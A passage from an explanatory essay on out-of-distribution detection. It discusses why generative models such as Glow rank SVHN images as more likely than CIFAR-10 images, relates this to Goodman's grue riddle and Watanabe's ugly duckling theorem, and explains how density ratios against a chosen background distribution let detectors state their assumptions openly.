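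Nalisnick and colleagues traced most of the house numbers' density advantage to Glow's stretching factor, which was larger for those images. But when they rebuilt the model so that the factor was the same for every image, house numbers still got higher densities. They concluded that the house-number dataset, SVHN, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation around them. Moving an image's pixels closer to mid-grey also raised its density.

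### Rival explanations

A year later, the same research group offered another explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). In many dimensions, the densest point may look nothing like a typical sample. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But so many sequences have about 75 heads that nearly every real run is one of them. These sequences form what information theorists call the "typical set", which is unrelated to people's judgments of typicality. The researchers' test therefore flags data whose log-density is too far above or below the training average. It flagged house numbers in several of the difficult cases, but it also depends on the coordinates,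 because after the flattening described above every case has exactly the average density and passes.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the failure through entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a model *P*<sub>θ</sub> scores data from a distribution *Q*, the average log-density is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta] = -D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q)$$

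where *D<sub>KL</sub>* measures how badly the model fits *Q*, and *H* is entropy. House numbers fit a CIFAR-10 model worse, which lowers their score, but they are also simpler images with less entropy, which raises it. If the difference in entropy is large enough, even a perfect model will prefer them. This account fits well with Le Lan and Dinh's. A reparametrization leaves *D<sub>KL</sub>* unchanged and shifts *H* by the average logarithm of the stretching factor, so the entropy term contains all of the average score's dependence on coordinates.

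In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested the entropy account by adding slight random noise to images of house numbers. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, Glow ranked almost all of them below the CIFAR-10 images. This supports the entropy account but doesn't isolate entropy as the cause, because noise can also worsen the fit. Kim and Yoon then used a separate pretrained network to judge how closely each test image resembled the training images, and added more noise to the less similar ones. This method worked about equally well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. The flow's density then mainly measured how much noise it received, and the information about content came from the other network.

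Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead attribute the reversal to errors in the models. They argue that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, so a perfect model would give house numbers zero density. They also show that a small error can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 impossible ones. A model that mistakenly spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the impossible images makes each of them slightly more likely than any normal one. Its average log-likelihood on normal data falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, and 99% of the images it generates are still normal.

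Other evidence suggests that the design of the model matters. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels rather than what an image depicts. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained flows on two separate clusters of points and tested them on points between the clusters. When the flow's underlying simple distribution had one peak, the points in between had an average log-density of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of points from the clusters. When it had two peaks, their average was −40.11.

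However, the failure doesn't require a deep network. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate bell curve to CIFAR-10 pixels. It almost always assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 0.02). They suggest the problem may lie in the geometry of high-dimensional probability. But a bell curve is a crude model of photographs, so Zhang and colleagues could still attribute the result to estimation error.

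Better generative models haven't solved the problem. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found the same reversal in a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports severe failures in a newer diffusion design. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), typicality tests and related corrections reduce the problem with CIFAR-10 and house numbers but leave other biases that come from the likelihood.

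The explanations are compatible. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the cause, since a perfect model of a distribution that excludes house numbers would give house numbers no density. Le Lan and Dinh's proofs show that even a perfect model isn't guaranteed to produce a sensible ranking if anomalies have some positive density, but they don't establish what went wrong in the 2018 experiment.

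That condition is the main point of dispute with Zhang and colleagues, who object correctly that no reparametrization can lift a case of zero density above a case of positive density, because the formula multiplies zero by a finite number. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes every density positive, and that nobody knows whether real anomalies are strictly impossible under the distribution of normal data. Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption that anomalies are impossible can't be tested. Even if it is true, it only separates possible cases from impossible ones. Any ranking of the possible ones, such as narrow and wide tubes, still depends on the coordinates.

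### Whether natural coordinates should count

Another objection is that the invariance principle is too strict. Nobody transforms photographs with a map built to swap two points before looking for anomalies. People choose what to record for reasons, so their coordinates carry information about which differences matter, and a detector should be allowed to use that information.

Results on tabular data support this objection. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* compared 14 detectors on 47 datasets, changing the columns only by linear rescaling. The density from a simple normalizing flow had the best average rank, with an average AUROC of 0.86. It did worse than chance on only one dataset, where most of the other detectors did too. The paper attributes the difference from images to tables having fewer features, usually under 100, and weaker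 correlations between them. Consistent with this, a flow trained on images from CIFAR-100, a dataset related to CIFAR-10, had a higher AUROC against house numbers when the images were compressed from 1,024 components to 30. The AUROC rose from 0.08 to 0.35, which is still worse than chance.

People often have several natural coordinate systems to choose from. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value, another standard way of describing colour. The conversion shifted the images' scores by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. An equal shift would have preserved their ranking, but these shifts differed by up to 1.58 bits, more than the average gap of 1.08 between the scores of CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh add that default features already contain transformations that nobody chose for detecting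 anomalies. For example, manufacturers tune cameras for particular tasks, and dataset makers shrink the images.

The principle also has a more basic problem. With two or more features, no useful detector can satisfy it using only the distribution of the data. The map in Proposition 2 moves one point to the place of another and leaves the distribution unchanged, so a detector that obeys the principle and uses only the distribution must classify both points the same way. This holds for any two interior points, so the detector must accept all interior points or reject them all.

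One could respond by dropping the principle or by giving the detector more than the distribution. Le Lan and Dinh choose the second and favour density ratios, in which the stretching factor cancels. Zhang and Wischik also defend such ratios as principled in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Dauncey and colleagues instead score a case by how strongly training on it would change the model's parameters. This score doesn't depend on the data's coordinates, because the stretching factor doesn't involve the parameters. However, Dauncey and colleagues caution that assumptions about which cases are close together are often built into the parameters themselves.

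The objection is therefore right about practice, since well-chosen coordinates can make density a good score. But accepting it means accepting Le Lan and Dinh's main point, that the ranking depends on prior knowledge as well as on the data. They advise stating that knowledge and justifying it.

### Discrete data

The proofs apply only to continuous quantities. A discrete item such as a word or a blood type has a probability, which, unlike a density, doesn't depend on how volume is measured. Giving each item a different new name leaves every probability unchanged, so it can't alter the ranking.

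The choice of categories can still change the ranking. Suppose 30% of a shop's shirts are red and 10% are blue. If the shop starts recording six equally common shades of red, each shade accounts for 5% of the shirts, so every red shirt is now in a rarer category than the blue shirts. The finer record adds information, so this change isn't a reparametrization. Le Lan and Dinh note that similar choices arise in deciding how to divide text into tokens.

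Digital images are also discrete, since each colour value is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. Renumbering these levels would not change the probability of any stored image. But a camera with a different brightness curve would group amounts of light differently when rounding them. This would change which scenes share a stored image and how probable that image is.

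## The philosophical case that similarity needs a chosen vocabulary

Splitting red into six shades changed which shirts were rare because it added information to the shop's record. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a choice of words can matter even when it adds no information. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he asked why people who have seen many green emeralds expect the next one to be green. David Hume had asked whether past regularities justify any prediction at all. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is why people extend some regularities to new cases but not others that fit the same evidence equally well.

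### Green and grue

Choose a future date, such as the start of 2030. Goodman introduces two colour words:

- A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before the date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before the date and it is blue.
- A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before the date and it is green.

An emerald can be grue without changing colour. Every emerald examined so far is green, and is therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after 2030 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. Goodman calls a predicate projectible if people may properly extend it from observed to unobserved cases. "Green" seems projectible and "grue" does not, and the riddle is to explain the difference.

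Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words are used to define it. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, explains how Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" mentions a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. This is our definition of "grue" with the words exchanged, so in that person's language "green" mentions a date. Any formal fault in one pair of words has an exact counterpart in the other.

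The riddle also applies to typical instances. Suppose a detector records each emerald's colour and whether it was first examined before or after 2030. The detector scores a new emerald by counting the recorded features that differ from those of the examples.

| Emerald | Green/blue record | Differences | Grue/bleen record | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples so far | green, before | 0 | grue, before | 0 |
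| Green, first examined in 2031 | green, after | 1 | bleen, after | 2 |
| Blue, first examined in 2031 | blue, after | 2 | grue, after | 1 |

If colour were the only column, a green emerald from 2031 would be ordinary under "green" and an outlier under "grue". If the records also include the date, anyone can translate between the two vocabularies without losing information, but the vocabularies still rank green and blue emeralds from 2031 in opposite orders. Renaming categories can't change how often each kind of case occurs, but nobody has yet seen an emerald of either colour from 2031, so frequencies can't rank them and the ranking depends entirely on the vocabulary.

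### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that all things are equally similar if every property counts, so counting them all is no substitute for choosing a vocabulary. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

The proof treats a property as the class of things that have it. Each of *n* objects can be in or out of a class, so there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible classes. A class that contains two particular objects can include or exclude each of the other *n* − 2, so there are 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> such classes, whichever two are chosen. Every pair therefore shares the same number of properties.

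Two ducklings, A and B, and a cygnet, C, can form eight possible classes: the empty one, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. The two ducklings are both in {A, B} and {A, B, C}. A and the cygnet are both in {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and B and the cygnet are both in {B, C} and {A, B, C}. Each pair shares two classes, so counting shared classes doesn't make the cygnet the odd one out. Counting differences doesn't either, because for every pair, four of the eight classes contain one member but not the other.

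To make the cygnet stand out, one has to give some classes more weight than others. If *w(K)* is the weight of class *K*, the similarity of *a* and *b* becomes

$$s(a,b) = \sum_{K \,\ni\, a,\,b} w(K)$$

Suppose {A, B} is the class of birds with yellow down, and it gets a weight of 10 while every other class gets 1. Ducklings A and B then have a similarity of 11, and each has a similarity of 2 to the cygnet, C. If B and C both hatched on a Tuesday and {B, C} gets the weight of 10 instead, duckling B and the cygnet have a similarity of 11, and duckling A has a similarity of 2 to each of them. Counting shared classes gives no reason to weight yellow down more heavily than hatching day.

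The theorem also covers features derived from other features, such as grue. Two yes-or-no columns, "green" (as opposed to blue) and "examined before 2030", yield 16 yes-or-no features, one for each way of assigning yes or no to the four possible combinations of values. Grue is the feature that is true when the two columns agree. Any two different combinations have the same value on exactly eight of the 16 features, so a detector that used all 16 would place the green and the blue emerald of 2031 equally far from the examples.

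Watanabe's theorem depends on giving every class equal weight, however arbitrary the class, which few people would accept. It shows that a similarity measure that treats all properties alike can't rank one pair of objects as more similar than another, but it doesn't imply that all weightings are equally good.

### Goodman's strictures on similarity

Goodman, in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", makes a similar counting argument. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything else. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. If things are more similar the more properties they share, every pair is equally similar. Goodman then considers counting only important properties, but objects that importance varies with context and interest.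 At an airport check-in desk, for example, a bystander may notice the shape, size and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares mainly about their weight, and a passenger about where a bag is going and whose it is.

In another stricture, on prediction, Goodman accepts that the future will be like the past, because it is bound to be like it in some way. Suppose a scientist has plotted several measurements that lie on a straight line. Wherever the next point falls, on the line or off it, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier points. Predicting that the next case will resemble the others therefore excludes nothing until someone says in what respect. Goodman suggests that the practice of induction may set the standards of similarity, rather than the reverse.

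He also shows that similarity between pairs doesn't determine what a group has in common. One disc might be half red and half blue, a second half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. A system that recorded only whether each pair shared a colour would record the same thing for these discs as for three plain red ones.

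Goodman compares similarity to motion, which also means little without a frame of reference. But he thinks similarity has a further problem, because naming the shared property makes the word "similar" redundant, whereas naming the frame completes a statement about motion. If we say that two bags are similar in weighing 20 kg, we are only saying that both weigh 20 kg. This is right for a single property, but not for a distance that combines ten weighted features, since no one shared property could replace it. Goodman himself says that comparative judgments often need such weights. His argument is therefore good evidence that similarity needs a specification, but much weaker evidence that it is useless once specified.

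### Whether grue is a real problem

Briggs (2015), in *The Problem of Grue Isn't*, attributes the puzzle to the choice of "blue". If Goodman had defined grue things as green before the date and *fast* after it, nobody would worry about an argument for fast emeralds. People expect the next emerald to be green because they expect whatever makes emeralds green to keep operating, and they know of no cause that would stop it on a particular date. Briggs adds that a similar word, meaning green before a suitable date and red after it, describes what leaves normally do in autumn, and the causes of that change are familiar.

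Knowledge of causes can settle which vocabulary to use. A gardener who knows about autumn would find a green leaf in December odder than a red one, even after seeing only green leaves all summer. A detector trained on the summer's leaves, with colour as its only feature, would flag the red one. Someone has to give the detector the causal knowledge it lacks. People gained that knowledge from earlier observations, which they also had to describe in some vocabulary.

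Norton makes a more careful case, using Goodman's symmetry against him. Physicists are used to perfectly symmetrical descriptions, such as those of the same events from two inertial frames in special relativity, and they usually treat them as different notations for the same facts. If someone translated all of science into grue-like terms, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" would probably also be two notations for one fact, or would differ in a way that nobody could express, so there would be no choice to make by induction. In ordinary life the symmetry fails because other facts distinguish green from grue, and a theory of induction may use those facts. Norton concludes that Goodman's riddle defeats only theories that cannot use them, above all the rule that seeing some As that are B supports "all As are B" for any predicate B.

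This reply defends science well, but it helps novelty detection less, because a detector that has only a list of examples in fixed columns follows something close to the rule that Norton gives up. Its data don't include the facts that distinguish green from grue, so its designer has to supply them by choosing the columns or the distance measure.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks an awkward vocabulary does limited damage. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) compares the grue language to a programming language that has no multiplication, only the function 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy*. A sensible programmer would define multiplication once and then stop using that function. A speaker of the grue language could also define "green" once, so an awkward vocabulary usually adds only a bounded amount to the length of a description, which matters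 less as the things to be learned become more complicated. Aaronson accepts that the vocabulary could still matter for predicting the colour of emeralds, and that why grue goes "against the grain of the world" remains a genuine question.

### Entrenchment and innate similarity

Goodman's solution was entrenchment. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, people should project the one whose predicates have the better record of use in past predictions. Every successful prediction about green things would have succeeded with "grue" too, but nobody made those predictions, so "green" has the better record. This answer is attractive because it needs no theory about which properties are real. It also describes how datasets often come about. Scorzato (2025) points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that successful past theories determine which features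 people record.

But Scorzato finds entrenchment hard to measure and sometimes misleading. A person can repeat a home experiment thousands of times a day, while physicists at CERN may spend twenty years preparing one, and it is unclear how much each should count. An old theory with a long list of ad hoc corrections is also better entrenched than a simple new theory that explains the same results, yet scientists rightly prefer the new one. A more basic worry is that if people had happened to speak the grue language, the same rule would have led them to expect blue emeralds.

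*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) summarizes the philosopher W. V. Quine's 1969 argument that entrenchment has an evolutionary basis. People find green things similar because evolution shaped their perception to respond to some properties and not others, and recognizing green things helped their ancestors survive. This inborn sense of similarity, which Quine called an innate spacing of qualities, picks out natural kinds, or groups of things that belong together. It gives people some reason, though not a conclusive one, to trust the predicates that come naturally to them.

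Natural selection can't have favoured green over grue for its accuracy, because all our ancestors lived before 2030, and creatures that sorted things by grue would have eaten the same plants and fled the same predators. Evolution probably favoured green because it was easier to use, since sorting by grue requires tracking the date as well as seeing colour. Quine's argument better explains why people agree so readily about ordinary objects, although psychologists have found that people's similarity judgments shift with context. It explains less about how we judge bank transactions or proteins, which no ancestor had to sort by eye. Quine expected this, as he thought that mature sciences would gradually replace the innate sense of similarity with their own theories.

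### Natural properties

Another reply is that grue is an unnatural property. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, lists this reply next to the complaints about time and definability. Its best-known form comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). Lewis held that a small minority of properties are perfectly natural, whatever anyone thinks or says, and that sharing them makes things genuinely alike. In his view, physicists aim to discover these properties, which might include mass and charge. Any other property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach it from the perfectly natural ones.

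If Lewis is right, the weights missing from Watanabe's count are facts about the world. "Yellow down" would outweigh "hatched on a Tuesday" even if nobody had ever looked at a duckling. Unlike entrenchment, these weights wouldn't change if people had spoken differently, which explains how a whole community could be wrong about which things are alike.

The difficulty is finding out which properties are natural. Scorzato gives the example of quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. It is hard to say why the concept of a quark is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that it appears in the best physical theories. But then naturalness can't help scientists choose theories in the first place. Scorzato adds that natural vocabulary doesn't guarantee sensible theories, because anyone can state a crude general law with a long list of exceptions in perfectly natural terms.

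The most natural vocabulary, in Lewis's sense, may be a bad one for detecting novelty in everyday objects. An atom-by-atom description of a burrito is about as close to Lewis's ideal as anyone could get, but, as the forum commenter objected, most near neighbours of a good burrito under that description are toxic. Lewis's theory could therefore be true and still be of little use for judging whether a burrito is safe to eat.

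### Convex regions and direct measurement

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical test for natural properties. He represents concepts as regions in a "conceptual space", whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size or time. A natural property is a convex region, so anything between two of its instances is also an instance.

Plotting colour against date of first examination shows how grue fails. For simplicity, colour here is a single wavelength, with blue below 490 nanometres and green above. A 500-nanometre stone first examined at the start of 2026 is green and early, so it is grue. A 450-nanometre stone first examined at the start of 2032 is blue and late, so it is also grue. A 475-nanometre stone first examined at the start of 2029 lies halfway between them, but it is blue and early and therefore bleen. Green has no such gap, because any stone between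 two green stones is also green, whatever its date.

The convexity test accepts green but not grue, as expected. It also fits common methods of novelty detection, since the region a bell curve treats as normal is convex. But what lies between two cases depends on the axes chosen. If someone plotted grue-hue instead of hue, swapping green and blue for stones examined after the cutoff date, green would have a gap and grue would not. Gärdenfors therefore needs a reason to start with hue rather than grue-hue.

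Scorzato tries to supply one from the practice of measurement. He first generalizes the riddle. Any theory, however complicated, can become a single short equation, Ξ = 0, if the definition of Ξ contains all the complications. Simplicity then seems to depend entirely on vocabulary. But according to Scorzato, a single direct measurement always gives a central value and a convex range of error around it. A thermometer can read 20 ± 1 °C, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose someone measures an emerald's colour at about midnight on the critical date, with small uncertainties in colour and time. In terms of hue and time, the range of error is one box. In grue terms it splits in two, because a green stone is grue just before midnight and bleen just after.

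To claim direct measurements of grue, a scientist would have to accept larger errors or postulate a new measurable quantity. Scorzato therefore counts two formulations as equivalent only if they agree both logically and in what can be measured and how precisely. The complexity of a theory *M* is then the length of its assumptions *P* in its shortest equivalent formulation:

$$C(M) = \min_{M' \equiv M} \text{length}\,[P(M')]$$

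This adapts the idea of measuring simplicity by program length, and uses measurement to limit which translations are allowed. "All emeralds are grue" needs extra assumptions, so it counts as less simple than "all emeralds are green". Scorzato wants only to make explicit the rule by which scientists choose between theories, and says he knows of no counterexample. He doesn't claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

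The split at midnight is a narrow basis for the distinction, because a better clock shortens the affected period. A second argument goes further, because it applies even well after 2030. A drawer of green emeralds couldn't then be sorted into grue and bleen without a record of when anyone first examined them. Scorzato applies the same reasoning to a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its supporters could shorten their theory by inventing a word for "people, except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld". But to use the word throughout science, they would need every survey on every subject to ask about Bielefeld.

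Scorzato's test is probably the best of the replies for excluding grue itself, because it identifies a practical difference that a new vocabulary can't remove. It doesn't settle milder choices that affect novelty scores, such as whether to describe a tube by its radius or by the flow through it. An inspector can measure either quantity with an error range that is one unbroken interval, so both pass the test, but they give opposite density rankings.

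### Predictive features that people cannot recognize

Buckner thinks that research on neural networks reopens the riddle by casting doubt on Quine's answer. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In one case, an invisible change to a photograph of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained only on adversarial images could classify new, ordinary photographs well. This result challenged researchers' initial assumption that fooled networks were reacting to accidental noise in their training images. Ilyas and colleagues also found that networks trained on images without the features that people can't recognize were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

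These features therefore carry useful information about what photographs show, although humans' innate sense of similarity doesn't pick them out. Quine's argument gives people a reason to start from the predicates they inherited but, as Buckner points out, it doesn't show that other predicates can't be projectible. He speculates that similar features helped AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition.

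The parallel with grue is imperfect, because researchers can test a network's features immediately on photographs it hasn't seen, but they can't use any emerald available today to tell green from grue. The parallel is closer when a photograph has been altered. A person and a network can agree on nearly all ordinary photographs and still disagree about whether to call an altered one a "panda". More ordinary photographs won't show which of them is right.

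A predictive feature may also be an artifact of the method that detects it. A lens flare indicates where the light was, but it isn't part of the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, flickering sunlight on one forest cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine. The migraine predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it. On the other hand, features that people can't see can be real. Birds with an extra type of colour receptor see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people.

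Buckner suggests running many different networks on the same data, since a feature that keeps appearing is less likely to come from the design of any one of them. Researchers could also check whether intervening on a feature has the expected effects. Treating the migraine, for instance, would not affect the forest. But he doubts that such tests can define an artifact without reference to anyone's aims. Lens flares are defects in most photographs, but J. J. Abrams filled his first *Star Trek* film with them, 721 by one fan's count, because he wanted the future to look bright.

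## The view that the comparison distribution should be stated openly

Goodman's riddle leaves the builder of a detector with a choice that can't be settled from the examples alone. One response is to make the choice openly by naming a background distribution. The builder generates artificial cases from this distribution and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the real examples from the artificial ones. A new case then counts as anomalous if the classifier labels it artificial.

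### Classifying data against a background

Practitioners were already using artificial cases as a rule of thumb when *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) explained what the method computes. In the paper's set-up, an unknown distribution *Q* produces the data, and the user chooses a known reference distribution μ. (This *Q* is different from the *q* of the first section, which described everything else.) The function *h(x)* is the density of *Q* relative to μ, so if *h(x)* is 3, cases like *x* are three times as common in the data as in the reference. The user also chooses a threshold ρ and counts a case as anomalous if *h(x)* is at most ρ.

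Now label every case from *Q* as 1 and every case from μ as −1, and mix them so that the real cases have a total weight of *s* and the artificial ones a total weight of 1 − *s*. By Bayes' rule, as in the first section, the probability that a case at *x* is real is

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}$$

A classifier that makes as few errors as possible calls a case real when this probability exceeds one half. That happens when *s h(x)* is greater than 1 − *s*, or in other words when *h(x)* is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*. If the user sets *s* = 1/(1 + ρ), then

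$$\frac{1-s}{s} = \frac{\rho/(1+\rho)}{1/(1+\rho)} = \rho$$

The classifier's boundary is therefore exactly where *h* = ρ, and the cases it calls real form the density level set.

By the same formula, the odds that a case is real are *h(x)*/ρ, so a classifier that outputs accurate probabilities also provides a novelty score. In *A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection*, Menon and Williamson (2018) prove that training with a suitable loss, such as the common logistic loss, recovers *h* as well as the boundary. They also design losses that estimate *h* accurately only where it is low, because a detector doesn't need the exact density of ordinary cases.

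Steinwart and colleagues stress that "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ". Two users with the same unlimited data can disagree about which cases are anomalous because they chose different references, even if neither made an estimation error.

### One dataset and two references

Suppose the data are uniform between 1 and 100, and ρ is 0.5, so the real cases have twice the total weight of the artificial ones. If the reference is uniform over the same range, *h* is 1 everywhere. The classifier then gives every value a two-thirds probability of being real, and nothing is anomalous.

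Another user might expect unusual values to be spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. This is a log-uniform reference, with density 1/(*x* ln 100). The density of the data is 1/99, so

$$h(x) = \frac{1/99}{1/(x \ln 100)} = \frac{x \ln 100}{99} \approx 0.0465\,x$$

The probability that a value is real is below 0.5 for every value below about 10.7. A value of 5 has a 32% probability of being real and is anomalous, while a value of 50 has an 82% probability and is normal. The low values are anomalous because only 10% of the data lie below 10.7, compared with 52% of the reference, even though low values are no rarer in the data than any others.

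The result also depends on the threshold ρ. With the log-uniform reference, lowering ρ to 0.1 moves the cut-off from 10.7 to about 2.1. With the uniform reference, every threshold below 1 accepts all the data, and every threshold of 1 or more rejects all of it. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (Zhou, Lau and colleagues, 2024) uses the same framework with neural networks and excludes this case by assuming that the data and the reference have different distributions.

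A stated reference also lets people compare detectors without any real anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues count the share of new data that a detector rejects, which they call the alarm rate, and the share of artificial cases that it accepts, which they call the volume. The total error is

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}\,(\text{alarm rate}) + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,(\text{volume})$$

With the log-uniform reference, rejecting everything below 10.7 gives an alarm rate of about 10%, a volume of 48% and a total error of 23%, compared with an error of 33% for accepting everything. No rule has a lower total error against this reference, but another rule could do better against a different reference.

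Steinwart and colleagues tried the method on 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer, summarized by 12 features for each hour. They chose a uniform reference, although they would have preferred one that captured anomalous behaviour, because the rival methods couldn't use such a reference. Their classifier and a mixture of bell curves did about equally well, and both did much better than a single bell curve and the one-class support vector machine.

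### Why density ratios survive a change of coordinates

The function *h* is a density ratio, and density ratios don't have the problem that Le Lan and Dinh identified in plain densities. When a smooth, reversible map *f* turns *x* into *z*, it divides the density of the data and the density of the background by the same stretching factor, so the factor cancels:

$$\frac{p_Z(f(x))}{q_Z(f(x))} = \frac{p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}}{q_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}} = \frac{p_X(x)}{q_X(x)}$$

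For example, the density of the tubes' radii was 2*x* at radius *x*. With a uniform background over radii, the ratio of the data's density to the background's is also 2*x*. In terms of flow rate, the data's density is 1/(2*x*²) and the background's is 1/(4*x*³), so the ratio is still 2*x*. An inspector who uses this ratio rejects the narrowest tubes whether the record sheet lists radius or flow rate.

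Ratios can also stay the same when the categories change. In the earlier shop, 30% of the shirts were red and 10% were blue. If the background has 20% of each, the ratios are 1.5 for red and 0.5 for blue. If the background's red shirts, like the shop's, split evenly into the six shades, each shade makes up 5% of the shop's shirts and 3.3% of the background, so its ratio is still 1.5.

In both examples, the background must be converted to the new description along with the data. If the inspector switches to flow rates and then chooses a new background that is uniform over flow rates, the ratio changes and the widest tubes become the anomalies. Similarly, the log-uniform reference is a uniform reference on a logarithmic scale. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a density is itself a ratio whose denominator is ordinary volume in the current coordinates. Changing the coordinates without converting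 the old background changes that denominator.

A density ratio therefore moves the choice into μ without removing it, and the range of possible rankings doesn't shrink. If someone wants the score of each case to be *r(x)*, a background proportional to *p(x)/r(x)* will produce that ranking, provided its integral is finite. Le Lan and Dinh found nearly the same freedom in the choice of coordinates. The advantage of a density ratio is that people can argue about the choice. If someone claims that fraudulent payments are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, a bank can check this against past fraud, whereas a decision to record payments on a logarithmic scale may look like a technical detail.

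### Backgrounds and what they assume

Le Lan and Dinh list several background distributions that researchers have used. They credit the computer scientist Christopher Bishop with interpreting ordinary density scores as ratios to a uniform background. The table also includes two other common choices, independently resampled features and real outliers.

| Background | Source of the artificial cases | Assumption about anomalies | Anomalies it can miss |
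|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Random values within each feature's range | Equally likely everywhere in the recorded coordinates | Those that gather where normal data are dense |
| Independently resampled features | Each feature's real values, shuffled separately | Ordinary values in odd combinations | Extreme cases whose features fit together |
| Noised data | Normal cases with random changes | Damaged versions of normal cases | Those that keep the structure noise destroys |
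| General compressor | An implicit distribution that favours files with short codes | Regular in ways common to many files | Those that the compressor also finds hard to shorten |
| Broader dataset | A large, mixed collection | Similar to the rest of the collection | Defects that the collection lacks |
| Real outliers | Known anomalies or stand-ins for them | Similar to the chosen outliers | New kinds of anomaly |

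Theiler and Cai proposed resampling in 2003 for images with many colour bands, and Theiler's talk about that paper inspired Steinwart and colleagues' work. In the earlier clinic example, suppose height and weight follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.7. Against a background that draws them independently, a person of 190 cm and 70 kg has a ratio of 0.03 and is clearly anomalous. A person of average height and weight has a ratio of 1.4, and one of 190 cm and 90 kg has a ratio of 5.0. The very tall, heavy person counts as *more* normal than the average one because independent draws rarely produce someone both so tall and so heavy. This background is therefore useful for finding mismatched records but not extreme people.

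A noised background can remove features that dominate a density without indicating novelty. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren and colleagues tried to recognize DNA from bacteria that a model had not seen in training. The probability a model gives to a DNA fragment depends heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C, and unfamiliar bacteria can have the same proportion as familiar ones. The researchers trained a second model on fragments with random mutations, which disrupt detailed patterns more than overall proportions, and scored each fragment by

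$$\log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

The AUROC rose from about 63% to about 75%. The same method worked much better on images. A model trained on pictures of clothing had given higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing, largely because the digits have more black pixels. Dividing these densities by those from a background model raised the AUROC from about 9% to about 99%. The researchers used separate outlier datasets to tune the amount of noise, so the background model still depended partly on examples of what the method was meant to detect.

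A compressor defines a background distribution because a code of *L* bits corresponds to a probability of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. The novelty score is the number of bits an image needs under the model minus the number it needs under the compressor. In the 2018 experiment, house numbers needed 1.075 fewer bits per colour value than CIFAR-10 images under the model. They will score as more novel on average only if their compressed codes are shorter than those of CIFAR-10 images by more than 1.075 bits per colour value. Simple images compress well, so this correction works in the right direction.

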